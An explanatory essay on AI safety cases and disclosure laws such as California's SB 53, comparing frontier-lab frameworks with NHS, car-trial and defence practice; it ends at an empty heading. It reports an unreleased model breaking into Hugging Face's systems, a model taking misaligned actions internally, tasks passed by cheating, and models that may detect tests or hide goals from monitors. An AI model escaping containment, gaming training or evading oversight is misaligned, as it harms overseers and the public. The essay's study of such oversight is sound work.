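A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the statute doesn't require it to use any. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved, though the developer can lawfully report that they weren't involved at all.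 The developer can include this information in a system card, which most large AI companies published before the law existed.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not set a limit on how much of this risk is acceptable. A developer could report that its new model posed a substantial catastrophic risk and release it immediately without violating SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed that, although its lawyers and customers would probably stop the release.

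The binding parts are the duty to follow the framework and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. A developer can redact its documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

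Models used only inside the company face lighter requirements. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation. For internal use, a large developer sends confidential summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Yet most of the worst routes to harm that DeepMind's reviewers and METR have described start with a model being used inside the company that built it, perhaps months before release.

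In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to describe California's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies some power to check. They present the law, SB 53, mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and they think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. On that view, SB 53 was written to find out more about dangerous releases, so the fact that it doesn't stop them is not a criticism of it.

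New York and Illinois have followed California. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois acted through SB 315, which Ziosi and colleagues also count among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

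State legislators may regulate outside assessment next. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for two bills that California's legislature had sent to the governor by September. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. As Lehane describes them, both bills address who is fit to do a review, which is sensible to settle before reviews become compulsory.

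The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress has several proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act, which would require leading companies to host outside evaluators. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants Congress to require testing and independent assessment from the few companies building the most capable systems. He concedes that those companies now "largely set their own rules".

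### Company rules and the thresholds that trigger them

In those rules, most duties depend on a capability threshold, a description of something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. If a model is below the threshold, the company does not have to present an argument about safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

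A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that the model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

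Before each release that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the report. If the scores stay below levels fixed in advance, the group can conclude that the model has not reached the High capability threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for deeper tests. If it decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI lists claims that such a report might make, for example that malicious users cannot get round the model's refusals, or that a misaligned model could not act without detection. These are what Clymer and colleagues call control arguments.

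OpenAI requires something like a safety case, but only for models over a capability threshold. The finding that a model is below the threshold is itself an inability argument, with the usual weaknesses, and it gets less scrutiny than the Safeguards Report it makes unnecessary. If the tests understate what the model can do, nobody writes the report that might have exposed the mistake. OpenAI tries to guard against this by treating any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is the right default because it leaves the company having to show that the model is safe.

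The thresholds have another problem now that OpenAI also uses them to comply with the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet SB 53 and the European code, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion instead. Yet the Frontier Governance Framework's upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model could plausibly contribute to 60 deaths while giving too little help to count as High. OpenAI says it adds safety margins when it decides whether to accept a risk, but it does not explain why thresholds written for one scale of harm would suit a much smaller one.

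One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI may do so only if it confirms the facts, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use another. But a safety case is supposed to show that a system is safe enough, and another developer's release of a model without safeguards does not help show that.

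### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. The leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. For the European code, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also have oversight. OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, and it will arrange third-party tests of a system's abilities when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

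In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A framework of this kind depends on the staff who run the tests and write the reports, so outsiders can't judge much about how well it works without knowing whether the team exists.

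The wording of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a safety case regime. The September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before the external launch of any model that has reached one of its capability levels, and extends this to large internal deployments. The company's own bodies do the reviewing. Google's examples, quoted in the LessWrong survey *All the lab's AI safety plans*, include the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model has reached none of the levels, so most models don't need a safety case.

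Anthropic has moved away from approvals tied to each release. The same survey, which describes the position in 2025, quotes Anthropic's plan for an affirmative case that would identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. According to the survey, high-risk cases would go to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version based on periodic risk reports covering all its models, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards.

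A periodic report can cover internal use and doesn't have to be written to a launch deadline, but it can arrive late. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report appeared in October and November, by which time any released models it covered would have been in use for months.

These policies have long been vaguer about outside oversight than about thresholds. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment, and expressed an intention to explore outside oversight.

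### OpenAI's rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet specified them, and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. It had not made that update by 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, then still in development, might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

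OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also required monitoring of every training run and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors examine the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that got out, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The company had decided how closely to watch the model by judging what it could do, and thresholds can fail through the same kind of misjudgement.

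On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra* and described the stronger safeguards it was preparing for release. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI kept its 2025 promise only if the safeguards it announced for this one model amount to the Critical standard it had said it would specify. Only OpenAI has the authority to decide that, and it has apparently not yet published the new framework.

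OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), summarises the proposed procedure, which borrows a good deal from older industries. After the training team writes its argument, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to this report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. Staff must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if they later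 find a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole. The board's safety committee gets access to the documents.

This is stricter than the 2025 framework because a single objection can stop the work, and the argument is due before training continues, when the developer can still change the model easily. The earlier deadline partly answers the complaint of Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. The process does little for independence, because a colleague in the same organisation is not separate enough to satisfy IEC 61508 for a system that could kill very many people.

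### Hospitals, cars and weapons

The NHS has required safety cases for software for more than a decade. In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy them. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report.

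If a hospital licensed the pharmacy chain's chatbot, the chain's report would cover what the chain controls, such as the filter and the leaflets. The hospital would need that report to write its own, which would cover conditions on its wards. For example, nurses might read the answers aloud to patients, or the pharmacist on call might go home at six. A chatbot that is safe enough on the chain's website could fail on the wards for reasons the chain could not know, and the hospital would have to reduce those risks or leave the chatbot off.

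No regulator has to approve either report in advance, although software that counts as a medical device needs separate clearance. Both safety officers work for the organisation whose system they are checking, so the NHS rules require no more independence than OpenAI does. The NHS rules are stricter because they apply to the whole system in its actual setting, and because a second organisation, which will be accountable to the patients, must satisfy itself that the system is safe before anyone uses it. Under SB 53, a company that buys access to a frontier model gets a published summary but has no duty to act on it.

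Britain requires full acceptance for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, and the safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of a careful and competent human driver. A named company stays responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and UL 4600, which calls for a safety case and an independent assessor, is voluntary. Older industries do not all require acceptance, and the same product can need it in one country but not in another.

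In British defence projects, the official who signs the safety case report and the duty holder who decides on use both work for the armed forces or the ministry that wants the equipment, so their acceptance is not very independent either. It still differs from disclosure, because a named person who could have refused has signed the argument. The Nimrod inquiry, for example, could identify who had signed.

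### Disclosure and acceptance

SB 53 requires a developer to report what it found, but the developer can do so at the moment of release. A true safety case regime keeps the system out of use until a reviewer accepts the argument that it is safe. Much of the older regimes' usefulness comes from that delay. If a regulator rejects an offshore operator's case, the operator has to improve the platform or the argument before producing any oil. A critic who finds a flaw in a transparency report can only object publicly, when the model is already in use.

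There are reasonable arguments for requiring only disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. Requiring a regulator to approve safety cases before release also takes a regulator who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Britain's offshore regulator could draw on decades of engineering and a hundred years of accidents. Nobody yet knows what a convincing argument looks like for a model that might recognise its tests and hide its goals, so a regulator today would have to approve weak cases or reject everything. Buhl and colleagues proposed a gradual route, in which governments first encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and later consider using them to judge compliance with regulation.

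Those reasons support waiting to give anyone a veto, but they are a weaker defence of letting the report and the product come out together. A rule could require companies to send the full argument to an outside reviewer some weeks before release, and allow the reviewer to publish an opinion on it. This would not require anyone to know what a perfect safety case looks like. It would have let METR report on Claude Opus 4.6 before the public had used the model for weeks, although METR would then have lost the reassurance it took from those weeks. Companies would object to the lost time, since they release new models every few months. But hospitals, carmakers and oil companies lose time in the same way, and most of their products could not kill as many people as the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

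## Why might a prototype have no reviewed safety case?

A prototype is a version of a system that a team builds to learn from before settling its design or use. It may lack a reviewed safety case because a full one would be premature, because the stakes are low or the law doesn't require one, because the developer is in a hurry or wants to keep secrets, or because nobody knows how to argue that such a system is safe. Some of these reasons justify putting off the full case, but none justifies letting people rely on the prototype as if it were finished.

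Suppose an English hospital is building a triage assistant for its emergency department. A nurse types a short note about each new patient, and a language model rates how urgently they need a doctor, from one (immediately) to five (when a doctor is free).

### An unsettled design and missing evidence

A top-level claim has to be about one system in one setting, and both are still changing for the hospital's triage assistant. The team rewrites the model's instructions most weeks, and it hasn't decided whether the assistant will rate children or whether nurses will see the rating before forming their own judgment. The outside review of DeepMind's argument took four person-months, and the triage assistant would be a different system by the end of a review that long.

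That is a sound reason not to argue yet that the finished assistant will be safe. But the team always knows what it will do next and can make a claim about that step. For example, it could claim that no patient will be harmed if version 12 runs on adults' notes for four weeks and nobody treating those patients sees the ratings.

Evidence is a harder problem, because the team needs it to justify real use but needs real use to get it. The team can start with old records of patients whose outcomes are known, then run the assistant silently on new arrivals. But few patients need a doctor at once. If the department sees 300 people a day and six of them are emergencies, four weeks of silent running would produce 8,400 ratings, of which only 168 could reveal a missed emergency. If the assistant missed none of the 168, the highest plausible miss rate by the rule of three would be 3/168, or about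 1.8 per cent. At six emergencies a day, the assistant could still miss one about every nine days.

### How British car trials do it

British defence projects open a safety case at the concept stage and add to it until the equipment enters service. Trials of self-driving cars show how the early stages of a safety case can work for a prototype that might kill someone.

Under the November 2023 edition of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice*, an organisation can test any level of automation on any UK road without a permit. The vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, and a driver or operator, inside or outside it, must be ready to take control. The code calls for a detailed safety case, proportionate to the risk, before the trial starts. The code is guidance, though a court may consider a failure to follow it.

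The safety case for a trial has to show that the trial is safe. This is easier than showing that the car can drive safely on its own, because a person can take over when the car makes a mistake. The safety case covers the vehicles, the roads and conditions, the training of the safety drivers and who manages the trial. The organisation tests each software version on the bench and in simulation, then on a closed track, and only then on public roads. It also records which version each car is running, so that a design change doesn't invalidate the safety case unnoticed.

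The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes PAS 1881, a specification for safety cases for automated vehicle trials. Its first edition, *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020), separated system safety from operational safety. System safety concerns whether the vehicle and its software work as they should, while operational safety concerns whether a particular trial can go ahead with its chosen route and driver and the people nearby. The trial's safety case is an argument for operational safety that draws on the results of the system safety work. The team can expand a single case as testing moves from track to road, and the track version can leave parts out.

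| Stage | Who can take over | What the safety case has to show | Must anyone accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | A safety driver or operator | This test is safe on this track | No permit, but the track has its own safety procedures |
| Trial on public roads | A safety driver or operator | This trial is safe on these roads | No permit, but insurers and road authorities may want to see it |
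| Pilot without a safety driver | Nobody | The vehicle drives at least as safely as a careful and competent person | Yes, government agencies |
| General use | Nobody, while the car drives itself | The same, for every vehicle of that type | Yes, the government |

The first two stages depend heavily on the safety driver, who may be tired, bored or too trusting. The Department for Transport's code suggests limits on hours, a back-up driver and some way to monitor attention. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car should slow down, stop or pull in somewhere safe. The department simplified and clarified the requirements for safety drivers in June 2026, according to the update history of its *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

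The current edition of the specification, BSI's *PAS 1881:2026*, applies only where the safety driver or operator sits in the vehicle and can intervene immediately. It also covers assurance of the override, so a trial organiser has to show that the driver's controls will work in an emergency before counting the driver as a safeguard.

Removing the driver changes what a safety case has to show. Applicants to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) have to show that the automated system can do all the driving safely and lawfully. Officials review the safety case and visit the operator to see whether it follows its own procedures. The operator must send a first report of a serious event, such as a collision, within 24 hours of learning about it. A June 2026 UK government consultation described an approval process for general use that also examines the manufacturer's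 test methods, safety management and safety culture.

In British car trials, a prototype normally has a safety case, but nobody outside has to approve it. The organiser should publish a shortened version and send it to the government. *TRL's SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London* is one example. TRL, a transport research company, wrote the case for test cars that used a driving system from the firm StreetDrone and always had a safety driver on board. TRL describes itself as an independent safety assessor, and Fowler, who wrote the 2020 specification, worked there. But because TRL wrote this case, it was not an independent reviewer of it, even though it was independent of StreetDrone. StreetDrone itself signed off the safety drivers as competent. The insurer had the best reason to read the case sceptically, since it would have to pay for a crash.

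### Low stakes, haste and secrecy

If the hospital's prototype suggested menus for the staff canteen, four person-months of review would be a waste of money. The team should still write an assessment, perhaps a paragraph long, of how bad the harm could be, how many people are exposed to it and how well anyone could control it.

Teams can mistake a small trial for a low-risk one. If four nurses use the triage assistant for a single shift, few patients are exposed, but any one of them could die of a heart attack that the assistant rated as indigestion. Having fewer patients should mean fewer deaths, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each patient.

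Haste is a common reason and usually a bad one, because a competitor's launch date has no bearing on whether a system is safe. Safety work does take money and time, however. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing the environments where it trains and tests models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Delay can also do harm. During an epidemic, a hospital might lose more patients by waiting for a finished triage assistant than by using a rough one. A hospital that believes this should compare the two risks in writing, which would be the start of a safety case.

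A developer with secrets can still have a reviewed safety case. It can publish only a shortened version, as the organisers of car trials do, or show the case to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Some developers may instead be worried about what a reviewer would find. Outsiders can seldom tell, because a developer can always reply that the design is still changing. Asking the developer what event will end the prototype stage helps, because a team that means to write a full case can usually name one.

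### What the EU's research exemption covers

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

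If the hospital were in Dublin, its team could run the assistant on old records under the second exemption, but letting nurses try it on arriving patients would not be exempt. Silent running is less clear but probably isn't exempt either, because the Act defines real-world testing by whether the test takes place outside a laboratory or simulation, not by whether anyone acts on the results.

The word "sole" also narrows the first exemption, so a commercial model isn't exempt just because some of its customers are scientists. A developer can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use, so a hospital that builds a tool and routinely uses it on its own patients has left the research stage, even if it never sells the tool.

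The Act also lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Once its rules for such systems apply, anyone who tests one in real conditions before launch will generally need a plan approved by the regulator and the consent of the people involved. Staff must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. These conditions resemble those for a car trial, except that the British code does not require prior approval.

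An exemption means only that this particular law does not apply. The hospital would still have to obey the law on medical devices, patient data and negligence, and an exempt prototype can be as dangerous as a regulated product.

### Unfinished models that can already act

"Prototype" describes how mature a system is, not how much harm it can do. A test car weighs about as much as a finished one and may be harder to control, because its developers have had less time to find its faults.

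AI models can act on real systems well before release. Many reinforcement learning tasks involve running code, so an unfinished model can reach other people's computers if the barriers around its training environment fail. One of OpenAI's models did this during testing, when it broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also had to build better monitoring for a model that had taken misaligned actions while OpenAI staff were using it. Yet the risk process in OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers released models, and covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight.

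OpenAI's September guidelines apply earlier, with documentation due before a reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. It is still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

According to 卜, the documentation should cover three things:

- Training: staff find and repair tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
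- Containment: staff put several layers of security around the model, keep attacking them to find holes, and store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: the most important alerts carry a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the run pauses automatically.

The leader in charge of a run is accountable for the argument, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. In late September, the company was still implementing the guidelines.

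This is much closer to a safety case for a car trial than to one for a finished product. The claim is that this run can continue in this environment with these monitors, and the automatic pause serves the same purpose as a car stopping when its safety driver doesn't respond. AISI's 2024 definition of a safety case allows for this, since it covers "a particular training or deployment context". The comparison with cars is limited because a model, unlike a car, may detect that it is being watched.

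OpenAI has also begun to build up evidence in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that while OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold in August, the company used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. But if new capabilities bring new complexity, as OpenAI believes, a small run may not reveal what a large one will produce. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

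A developer may have no full safety case for the most capable models because nobody knows how to write one. Inability arguments stop working as models improve. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues still called the debate about frontier safety cases "nascent".

This is probably the most worrying reason on the list. The hospital's team can expect to finish its argument with more work, but the developer of a very capable model may not know what work would be enough. Until it does, the missing safety case is more than a formality, and the developer has good reason to keep the model contained.

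### What a prototype should have instead

A prototype can do without a full safety case for a while if its developer writes down six things before anyone uses it. The table shows what the hospital might write for four weeks of silent running.

| What the team needs | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| A stated purpose | Find out whether the assistant's ratings of adults match those of senior nurses who read the same notes the next day |
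| Limits on users and permissions | Three researchers see the ratings. The assistant reads a copy of each note and cannot change records, order tests or send messages |
| Known hazards | A nurse sees a rating and is swayed by it; notes leak; copying them slows the computers at the triage desk; the assistant spots an emergency that the nurse missed, and nobody looks until the next day |
| A named person responsible | One emergency consultant, who can end the trial |
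| A way to stop it | The consultant or the nurse in charge can cut off the supply of notes, and ordinary triage carries on |
| Conditions that trigger a full case | Anyone treating patients is going to see a rating; the assistant is going to get permission to change something; the hospital wants to keep it running after four weeks |

The last hazard is the most difficult. Suppose the assistant rates a patient as one and the nurse has rated them as four. The hospital could have a researcher phone the nurse in charge, but then the assistant would be influencing treatment and the trial would no longer be silent. Or it could leave the ratings unread until the next day, on the grounds that patients get the same care as they would without the trial. Either choice is defensible if the consultant makes it beforehand and records why, which is much better than discovering the problem after a patient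 has died.

The team should also keep a log of each rating, the version that produced it and what the nurse decided. Test cars carry recorders for the same reason, so that investigators can tell who or what was in control. The department's code also recommends that trial organisers plan how to scale down, pause or end a trial, and rehearse what they will do if something goes wrong. At the hospital, somebody should cut off the notes once, on a quiet morning, to check that the triage desk's own system keeps working.

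The hospital reaches the first trigger when it wants nurses to see the ratings. The NHS standards would then require safety cases from the manufacturer and the hospital before the assistant goes live, and here the hospital may also be the manufacturer. It can still keep the safety claim narrow by having nurses record their own rating before they see the assistant's, and by allowing the assistant to raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. A rating that is too low could then do little damage, but one that is too high could still do some, because every patient who moves up the queue makes somebody else wait longer.

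The nurse now has the safety driver's job, so the hospital needs evidence that nurses can do it. It could run practice sessions with actors as patients, plant wrong ratings and count how many the nurses overrule. It should repeat the sessions after a couple of months, since nurses may check the assistant less carefully after seeing it rate a few hundred patients correctly.

### What a notice of no review tells the user

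If the triage screen displays "Prototype: not safety reviewed", a nurse who reads it knows not to assume that anyone independent has checked the assistant. This is useful because people tend to trust software that a hospital has installed.

From the notice, the nurse can't tell whether the team never wrote a safety argument, wrote one that nobody has read, or had a reviewer who started work and gave up. The notice also leaves out the mistakes the assistant tends to make, the patients it is meant for and whom to call when it goes wrong. It isn't evidence that the assistant is dangerous, since the canteen's menu planner could carry the same notice. The patients in the waiting room bear most of the risk but can't see the screen.

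A better notice would give the version number and tell nurses to use the assistant only for adults and to rate each patient themselves first. If the team had found in tests that the assistant rated some women's heart attacks too low, the notice would warn nurses of that. It would also name the consultant in charge and explain how to switch the assistant off. Nurses on a busy night will still stop reading the notice, so the team should enforce limits in software where it can, for example by making the assistant refuse to rate anyone under 18.

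A notice also does not pass responsibility to its reader. Under the department's code, responsibility for a safe trial "always rests with those organising the trial", and the hospital should apply the same principle to its own trial.

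## What follows if a system is used before its review is complete?

Anyone who uses a system before its review is complete risks encountering any fault the review would have found, for as long as the review takes. What the developer learns may justify that risk if only a few hundred people use the system and somebody can switch it off. It seldom does if the system has millions of users or could cause irreversible damage.

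### Five situations

A system without a finished review can be in one of five situations, and the person deciding whether to use it knows something different in each.

| Situation | What the decision-maker knows | What the decision-maker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety case | Perhaps some test results, and that nothing has gone wrong so far | A statement of what the system is safe for, and reasons to believe it |
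| A safety case without a review | The claim, the author's reasons and the doubts the author thought of | The doubts the author missed |
| Review after release | On release day, only what the author wrote; some weeks later, the reviewer's opinion | Any chance to act on that opinion before people start using the system |
| Release with findings still open | Which specific doubts remain | How much harm those doubts could lead to, unless somebody has worked it out |
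| Limited trial under review | How many people the system can affect this week, and who can stop it | Good evidence that the system will be safe for everybody else |

In the review of DeepMind's scheming argument, doubts that the author had missed made up half of the reviewers' list.

An open finding is a reviewer's doubt that nobody has yet settled or formally accepted. A decision-maker may know more about a release with ten open findings than about one with none, because an empty list can also mean that nobody looked. The officials who signed off the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft wrongly thought the work was finished.

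A limited trial can also become a release without anyone deciding to release the system. If four nurses start using the hospital's triage assistant and the number of users doubles every two weeks, 256 nurses will be using it after 12 weeks.

### What not waiting costs

Suppose a company has built a program that listens to a doctor's consultation and writes the notes. An outside review will take 60 days and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault that causes one serious incident per 10,000 uses, such as a missing allergy that leads to a dangerous prescription. Doctors would use the program 50,000 times a day. If the company releases it now and corrects the fault only when the review ends, the expected number of incidents is

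0.2 × (50,000 × 60) ÷ 10,000 = 60.

A pilot of 500 uses a day would cause an expected 0.6 incidents. These figures average two very different outcomes. With a full release, there is an 80 per cent chance that the review finds no such fault and a 20 per cent chance that it finds one that has already caused about 300 incidents.

Delay has a cost too. Tired doctors forget to write things down, so suppose the program prevents one serious incident per 100,000 uses.

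| What the company does for 60 days | Uses | Expected incidents from the fault | Incidents the program prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a pilot | 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Release to everyone | 3 million | 60 | 30 |

Waiting is better here because a full release causes 60 incidents and prevents 30. The two numbers would be equal if the program prevented one incident per 50,000 uses, which is the 20 per cent chance of the fault multiplied by its rate of harm. The number of users and the length of the review change both numbers in the same proportion, so they don't affect whether waiting is better. A company can't justify skipping a review by saying it will take a year instead of two months, since a year of early use would also cause about six times as many incidents.

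Much of the benefit would be doctors' time. If each note saves a doctor two minutes, using the program 60 days earlier would save 100,000 hours. The company that sells the program should not decide alone whether that outweighs 30 extra incidents.

The 20 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation because nobody can look it up before the review. If the true chance were 2 per cent, a full release would cause an expected six incidents and prevent 30, so the company would be right to release the program now. A company keen to launch has a reason to guess low.

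A pilot is worth running because of what the company learns. On these averages alone, either waiting or a full release always beats a pilot, which brings 1 per cent of the harm and 1 per cent of the benefit of a full release. If the fault exists, 30,000 uses have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one incident. If the pilot ends without one, the chance that the fault exists falls from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

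A full release would reveal the fault much sooner, after about five hours on average. But the company needs time to recognise the incident, trace it to the program and switch the program off. If that takes a week, a full release causes another 35 incidents on average, while the pilot causes about a third of one.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A pilot protects people much less if a single incident could be a catastrophe. With the fault in this example, a pilot cuts the number of incidents a hundredfold compared with a full release, but it only lowers the chance of at least one incident within 60 days from 20 per cent to 19 per cent.

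Pilots do better against rarer faults. If the fault occurred once in ten million uses, the pilot would cut the chance of an incident from about 5 per cent to 0.06 per cent, but it would almost certainly not reveal the fault. When the possible harm is this bad, the developer should either wait or remove the permissions the program would need to cause it.

Publishing a model's weights also changes the answer, because the company can't recall the copies. Suppose the company publishes the note-taking model, the reviewers find the fault on day 60, and people keep using the old copies at the same rate. The expected number of incidents over five years is then about 1,800 instead of 60. To justify publishing before the review, the program would have to prevent one incident in about every 1,600 uses. Many users would probably move to a corrected version, which would lower both the expected number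 of incidents and the required rate of prevention, but criminals who want the faulty version could keep it. The company also can't run a pilot with published weights, although it can run one on its own computers before publishing them.

### What weeks of public use can show

METR finished its review of Claude Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released the model. METR began the official review on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later and submitted an updated version for Anthropic's publication check on 4 March. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, and METR based its verdict partly on the absence of major incidents and surprising new abilities in that time.

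Those weeks are good evidence against frequent and obvious failures. If Opus 4.6 had done serious visible damage in one conversation in 10,000, someone would have noticed within days.

Three weeks without a major incident are poor evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, they rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above one incident a week. A model that caused one major incident a year would get through three weeks without one about 94 per cent of the time. A perfectly safe model would always do so, so the quiet weeks barely distinguish the two. They provide no evidence against a model that hides its goals and waits, because it would have the same clean record. Major incidents can also go unnoticed for months, as when Anthropic discovered in August what an early version of Opus 4.6 had done in January.

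The lack of surprising new abilities is better evidence. Many customers had commercial reasons to get the most out of the model, and many of them would have publicised anything spectacular. METR's second main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the model's limits, and customers' use of the model supplied some of that evidence. But criminals don't publicise what they manage to do, and the public cannot test what the model could do with the access Anthropic's staff give it.

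### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

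The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the emergency, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

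The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the testing.

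A finished review would very plausibly have helped. A reviewer could have learned about the disabled brakes, the one-second delay and the missing second crew member from documents and interviews, without solving any difficult problem in AI. All three made the car depend more on one person's attention, so the obvious next question was how Uber knew its drivers were watching the road. Organisers of British car trials now have to answer that question in their safety cases. But a reviewer who looked only at the software's test results might not have asked it, and nobody in Arizona had the job of keeping the cars off the road until Uber had an answer.

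### Note-taking tools in the NHS

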